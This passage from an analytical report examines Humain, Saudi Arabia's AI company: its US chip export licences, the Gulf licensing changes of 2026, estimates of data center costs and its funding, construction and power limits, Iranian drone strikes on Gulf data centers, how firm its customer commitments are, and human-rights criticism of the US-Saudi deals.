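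Soliman supported the sales but wanted the department to publish its requirements, which he thought should cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. His reasons were largely commercial, as he thought chipmakers and data center operators would invest more readily if they knew the rules. He also asked for a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because a chip loses much of its value once the next generation appears.

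### The October 2026 expansion

Of the 84 MW that Humain announced in October 2026, it planned to start installing the 14 MW of B300s before the end of the year. The 70 MW of Vera Rubin chips would follow in 2027, with 50 MW for an unnamed US customer by June and 20 MW for Humain's own cloud service by July or August. EconoTimes, citing The National, reported that both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. Humain gave no contract value and did not say whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets.

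If it does count, the first cluster and the expansion together come to about 45,000 chips, or 7.5% of the 600,000, almost a year into the three-year period. The 120,000 chips that Humain has promised to Together AI could raise that share considerably if they are NVIDIA's, but their maker is not public.

The 45,000 chips also exceed the 35,000 authorized. The first cluster would use 18,000 of that allowance, and the B300s perhaps another 6,000. That leaves about 11,000 GB300s, but the second phase has 21,000 chips of a more powerful generation. The 13,000 AMD chips due in 2026 would also use up the remainder if they count one for one. Humain therefore seems to need a larger allowance by 2027, unless the US customer obtains its own license.

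The Commerce Department does not seem to have announced a second authorization for Humain by December 2026. It may have granted one privately, since it does not normally publish individual licenses.

### New rules for the Gulf

The UAE now has much easier access to chips than Saudi Arabia. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries, mostly close American allies, that qualify for more exemptions from licensing. The department cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran and its investment in the United States. Saudi Arabia is not in the group. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, no longer need licenses for advanced AI chips.

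Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the change. She cited reported concerns that technology could reach China, and said an Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought a 49% stake in the Trump family's crypto company. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system would end the administration's internal debate over such licenses, which had been contentious partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers.

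The change puts Humain at a disadvantage with its own partners. Amazon and xAI are among the American companies that can now bring chips into the UAE without a license, but they or Humain would still need a license to bring the same chips to Riyadh. A company choosing between the two countries has to weigh the licensing delay against whatever Humain can save it on electricity and construction. However, Hancock reported that the UAE's G42 can buy chips without a license only until 2027 unless it changes its structure. Soliman told her that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar deal.

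In November 2026 the US government issued a rule on remote access, the risk that Chorzempa had raised 18 months earlier. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

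The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. It restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries, and Saudi Arabia has long been in one of them. Humain should therefore expect to keep applying for licenses.

Humain may lose little business by turning away Chinese customers, since the customers it has named are mostly American or European. Checking who uses its chips could be harder. Together AI, for example, will rent Humain's chips to developers who may have customers of their own, so Humain will depend on Together AI to know whether a Chinese company is among the end users.

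## Why did observers doubt the money and the timetable, and what has happened since?

The Saudi and American leaders announced very large sums but almost no dates. A year later, Humain has secured only a small part of the money its data centers would need, mostly from other Saudi state entities. It has started building, but its largest campus will not open before late 2027.

### The trillion-dollar pledge

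Michael Ratney, a former US ambassador to Saudi Arabia, thought Trump had come away with a "trillion-dollar soundbite". In CSIS's *Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump*, he compared the two governments' wording. The White House announced that the kingdom would raise its investment commitments in the United States to almost $1 trillion, but the crown prince said only that the visit's agreements would amount to almost $1 trillion of "real investment and real opportunity" in many areas. Ratney noted that creating opportunities does not necessarily put money into the American economy.

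Trump and the crown prince had both already spoken of $1 trillion when Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025. The White House put the total at $600 billion that day, and signs at the conference showed just over $300 billion, according to *Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive* (Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues, 2025).

The $1 trillion pledge equals about 80% of Saudi Arabia's annual output, which Gause (2025), in *Trump-MBS summit*, expected to be about $1.25 trillion in 2025. He put PIF's assets at about $1 trillion, and Hancock put them at $900 billion in September 2026, so the fund could not cover the pledge even by selling everything it owns. The crown prince set no deadline, and Gause thought the investment might take decades. Spread over ten years, it would cost $100 billion a year, or 8% of 2025 output. The kingdom hopes to attract $100 billion a year from foreign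 investors by 2030, but it attracted $20.7 billion in 2024.

Oil prices made the pledge look harder to keep. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was at about $65 a barrel in November 2025, while Bloomberg Economics had estimated in May that the Saudi budget needed at least $96. *Trump's trillion-dollar Saudi deal could reshape markets* (Macias, 2025) quotes Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy as saying that "Saudi finances are in bad shape". He also objected to the word "investment", since much of the money would buy aircraft, tanks and computer chips. Saudi Arabia had also spent only about $92 billion, or a fifth, of the $450 billion it promised during Trump's first term, according to an estimate in The Next Platform's *Saudi Arabia Has The Wealth*.

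Trump separately claimed at the forum that companies there were signing $270 billion of deals. Martin (2025) reported in *MBS brings home a 'Saudi First' agenda from US visit* that the Saudi government gave the same figure, but neither government seems to have published a list that adds up to it. Semafor's *Saudi leader's Washington visit has plenty of fanfare but few details* reported that even members of Congress who met the crown prince that day did not know the specifics of some deals. The economist Rachel Ziemba called the announcements "political theatre", as Maluleke reported in *The Reality Behind Saudi Arabia's AI Push*. Ziemba argued that both governments wanted to show strength while facing pressure to keep their capital at home.

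The crown prince had answered this kind of criticism in the Oval Office by saying, "We are not creating fake opportunities to please America" (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Saudi Crown Prince says $1tn US investment pledge fits kingdom's business strategy*). Some analysts also thought the kingdom could afford the sum. E.J. Antoni, chief economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told Macias that $1 trillion was possible "over many years". The Foreign Affairs Forum, a Dubai research group quoted in Global Finance's *Saudi Arabia*, said most analysts believed the kingdom had the resources, especially if it borrowed or brought in partners. But it warned that the pledge could take money from projects at home and strain the budget if oil revenue fell.

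The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because Antoni and Gause both allowed for a very long timetable. A country can easily afford a pledge with no deadline, since it can spread the spending over many years, and it is almost impossible for it to break that pledge.

Neither government appears to have published a running total since. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI clearly counts as Saudi money invested in the United States, but it is 0.3% of the pledge. The $50 billion the crown prince promised to spend on semiconductors for Saudi Arabia would be valuable business for NVIDIA and AMD, but it fits Henderson's description of a purchase.

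### What the data centers would cost

In May 2025, AMD and Humain set an upper limit of $10 billion for 500 MW. At that rate, the xAI site would cost $10 billion and the joint venture's 1 GW would cost $20 billion, for a total of $30 billion.

That estimate is rough and probably too low. The companies did not say whether the $10 billion included the buildings, and The Next Platform took it to mean AMD's computer systems. In October 2026 Humain invited bids to build a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) valued the construction contract at $1 billion. If the $10 billion covers only hardware, buildings at the Riyadh price would add $15 billion, for a total of $45 billion.

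Other estimates support the same conclusion. The brokerage Bernstein calculated that data centers with NVIDIA's systems cost about $35 billion per gigawatt, well below NVIDIA's own estimate of $50–60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, expects sites with the newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

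| Source of the estimate | Cost per GW | Cost of 1.5 GW (xAI site and joint venture) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and Humain, upper limit | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| The Next Platform, NVIDIA hardware only | $28 billion | $42 billion |
| Bernstein | $35 billion | $53 billion |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin systems | Up to $47 billion | Up to $71 billion |
| NVIDIA | $50–60 billion | $75–90 billion |

The $30 billion also excludes most of the planned 600,000 NVIDIA chips. All 600,000 would fill about 8,300 racks and cost about $49 billion, using Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million for each rack and its share of the building. Part of that sum would pay for chips at xAI's site and part for data centers in the United States, so it cannot simply be added to the $30 billion.

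None of these figures include running costs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW data center in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, with the price of buildings and equipment spread over their useful lives. On Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, so even free power would cut the total by only about 7%, much less than the saving Amin claims.

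Amin's budget was much smaller than any of these estimates. In May 2025 he put the cost of 6.6 GW at $77 billion, or less than $12 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the price of the buildings alone. He was presumably counting on tenants or partners to buy most of the chips.

### Where Humain is finding the money

PIF has less money available for Humain than it appeared to have in 2025. Gause noted in November 2025 that the fund was already cutting back abroad to pay for projects at home. By September 2026 it had told its companies to rely less on state money, according to Kurt Davis of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, who spoke to Hancock.

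Humain has begun preparing the stock-market listing that Amin wants by 2029. Davis thought a listing would bring in permanent capital and make borrowing cheaper, because lenders would see audited accounts. But he saw a problem with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would be selling the public shares in a half-built business with most of its spending still ahead.

Meanwhile, Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data center fund. The money would help pay for 250 MW of capacity it is building with a Saudi company, Al Moammar Information Systems, which might expand to 1 GW, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات*. At the price of the Riyadh contract, $2.5 billion would pay for the buildings for 250 MW, with nothing left for chips.

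Humain also signed two loan agreements in November 2026, worth up to $667 million, with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender. They follow a January framework for up to $1.2 billion and 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). One loan, of up to $293 million, is for chips that would use about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The chip loan covers a tenth of the capacity in the January framework, and at Bernstein's prices it would pay for little more than half of the hardware for those 25 MW.

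With Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash, Humain has lined up about $3.3 billion. The planned fund would raise that to $5.8 billion, still less than a fifth of the $30 billion estimate. Humain would not have to pay all of that estimate, since AMD and Cisco will share the joint venture's costs and xAI may pay for some of its own site. PIF has also put in money, though the amount does not appear to be public. However, Humain's xAI shares cost more than the cash from Aramco.

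Hancock described a company turning to outside investors, but so far the funding has mostly been state money, moved through Aramco and Infra. Foreign capital may come through the new fund or through Humain's $3 billion deal, signed in October 2025, with AirTrunk, a data center builder owned by the American investment firm Blackstone. Private lenders could also supply a large share if Humain can show them long contracts with reliable tenants.

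### Construction and power

Maluleke wrote after the forum that many of the agreements "lacked concrete milestones". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) judged many of the visit's deals to be "less than meets the eye" because they were either headline numbers or initial agreements that needed more negotiation.

The plans were also very large for Saudi Arabia, which had 467 MW of data centers in early 2026, less than the capacity of xAI's one planned site. The kingdom had added about 400 MW in a little over four years, or nearly 100 MW a year. It now aims for 3 GW by 2030, according to Al-Kinani (2026) in *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. Reaching that target would require adding more than 500 MW a year, over five times the recent pace.

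The best evidence on the timetable comes from Oxagon, where Humain and DataVolt broke ground around the start of September 2026. In February 2025, before Humain existed, DataVolt had agreed with Neom to build a 1.5 GW first phase there by 2028 for about $5 billion. The whole campus is now planned at 1.5 GW. MEED reports that the first 100 MW, part of a 360 MW phase, should be available in 2028. Arab News reports that operations will start in stages from the last quarter of 2027. On either schedule, the site will have perhaps a fifteenth of the capacity DataVolt originally promised for 2028. DataVolt hopes to shorten its construction times, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026).

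Neom's record gave observers another reason for caution. *The pomp, circumstance, benefits, and costs of the trillion-dollar US-Saudi Investment Summit* (Bronson, 2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed Neom among the crown prince's projects that had run into serious trouble. But Bronson also thought AI gave his economic program a focus it needed, and that the government could move resources to it from the struggling megaprojects. A data center is also a much more ordinary project than the 105-mile-long, car-free city also planned for Neom.

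Humain's other projects are at an earlier stage or behind their original schedule. In October, it put a 100 MW site in Riyadh out to tender, with an option to double its size. Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco has delayed its first large phase to 2027.

Power is a limit even in energy-rich Saudi Arabia. Al-Kinani reports that the country may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030 to support its data centers, along with high-voltage substations and large batteries. Amin has said that more than 15 GW is available. Both could be right, because a data center can't use power from the national grid until a line and a substation connect it. Humain borrowed more for grid connections than for chips in November, which suggests that it sees the same problem. Nexithon Technologies read the loans as a bet that connections will become scarcer than chips. If they do, paying for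 1 GW of connections early is sensible, though Humain won't have enough computers to use them all for years.

### The war with Iran

Few of the doubts raised in November 2025 concerned an attack on the data centers. On 7 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. In April, Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in the UAE, which the Emirati government denied. Days later, the Iranian Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening technology sites in the region, with footage of the Stargate campus that OpenAI is developing in the UAE. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists these incidents and concludes that the Gulf states can no longer claim to be geopolitically stable.

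None of these incidents was in Saudi Arabia, and Humain said in September that its schedule had not changed. The start of work at Oxagon and the customer agreements of October partly support that claim, since both came after the attacks. But the company's targets are for 2030 and 2034, so a delay of a few months in 2026 would be hard for outsiders to detect.

The war may affect Humain's costs more than its schedule. Drones have now hit a large American company's servers in the Gulf, so insurers, lenders and tenants could reasonably ask for better terms. Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is much farther from Iran than Humain's site in Dammam on the Gulf coast, though distance gives only limited protection against long-range drones.

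### Will there be enough customers?

Three weeks before the forum, Alsaar and El-Tabei (2025) wrote in *Saudi chases AI ambitions with homegrown firm pitched to global investors* that Humain was entering a sector some feared was "a bubble ready to burst". They recalled the dotcom crash, when investors lost vast sums on internet companies. The Nation (2025) went further and called the spending on AI data centers "unjustifiable".

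Humain is more exposed to a bubble than Amazon or Google, which can use spare computers for their own products, because it has only a small business of its own. Most of a data center's cost comes before it earns anything, and the chips lose value quickly whether or not anyone uses them. In Epoch AI's model, the annual cost of a 1 GW site rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and an owner without tenants would still have to bear most of it.

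Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Alsaar and El-Tabei that Saudi Arabia was short of AI talent and was competing with the UAE and with richer, more established American firms. He added that its capital was of little use without American permission to buy chips. Saudi Arabia has since received only part of that permission.

The crown prince replied that Saudi Arabia itself has "a huge demand" for computing power. But Humain's largest known customers are foreign, and its agreements with them are less firm than the announcements suggest. Nebius, based in the Netherlands, would take up to 50 MW of the first 100 MW at Oxagon. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes this as a preliminary framework agreement, so Nebius can probably still withdraw. The National reported that an unnamed American customer for another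 50 MW had not signed a final contract either. Together AI's 250 MW will bring Humain only a share of revenue.

These three customers account for about 350 MW on paper. None is known to have guaranteed Humain a fixed payment, the commitment a bank would most want to see. Nebius, like Together AI, rents computing power to others, so its need for Humain's capacity depends on how much it can resell.

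Far less capacity is running. The AMD systems that went live in August probably draw less than 40 MW, and Humain has not said how many customers use its NVIDIA chips.

Humain may also create more of its own demand by investing in customers, as it did with Luma AI. Amin says a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more could launch by the end of 2026. He says it will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the kingdom.

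The general fear of a bubble has not come true so far. The prices that Google and Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026 suggest that good chips were still scarce. The shortage will help Humain only if it lasts until the company's buildings open, most of them in 2027 or later.

### Human rights

Some critics objected to the deals over human rights, whether or not the kingdom could pay for them. The Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups asked the US government to press the crown prince to release detained journalists, activists and writers, Global Finance reported. The visit was his first to the United States since agents of his government murdered the Saudi journalist and *Washington Post* columnist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. He has denied ordering the killing.

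Bronson argued that the AI deals themselves could make matters worse by diverting huge amounts of energy from local people and giving American companies indirect access to minerals from countries with brutal governments. The energy risk depends on whether Saudi Arabia builds new power plants as fast as data centers. The Nation argued that the crown prince has gained influence in the United States by helping to finance the American AI boom, while cracking down harder at home.
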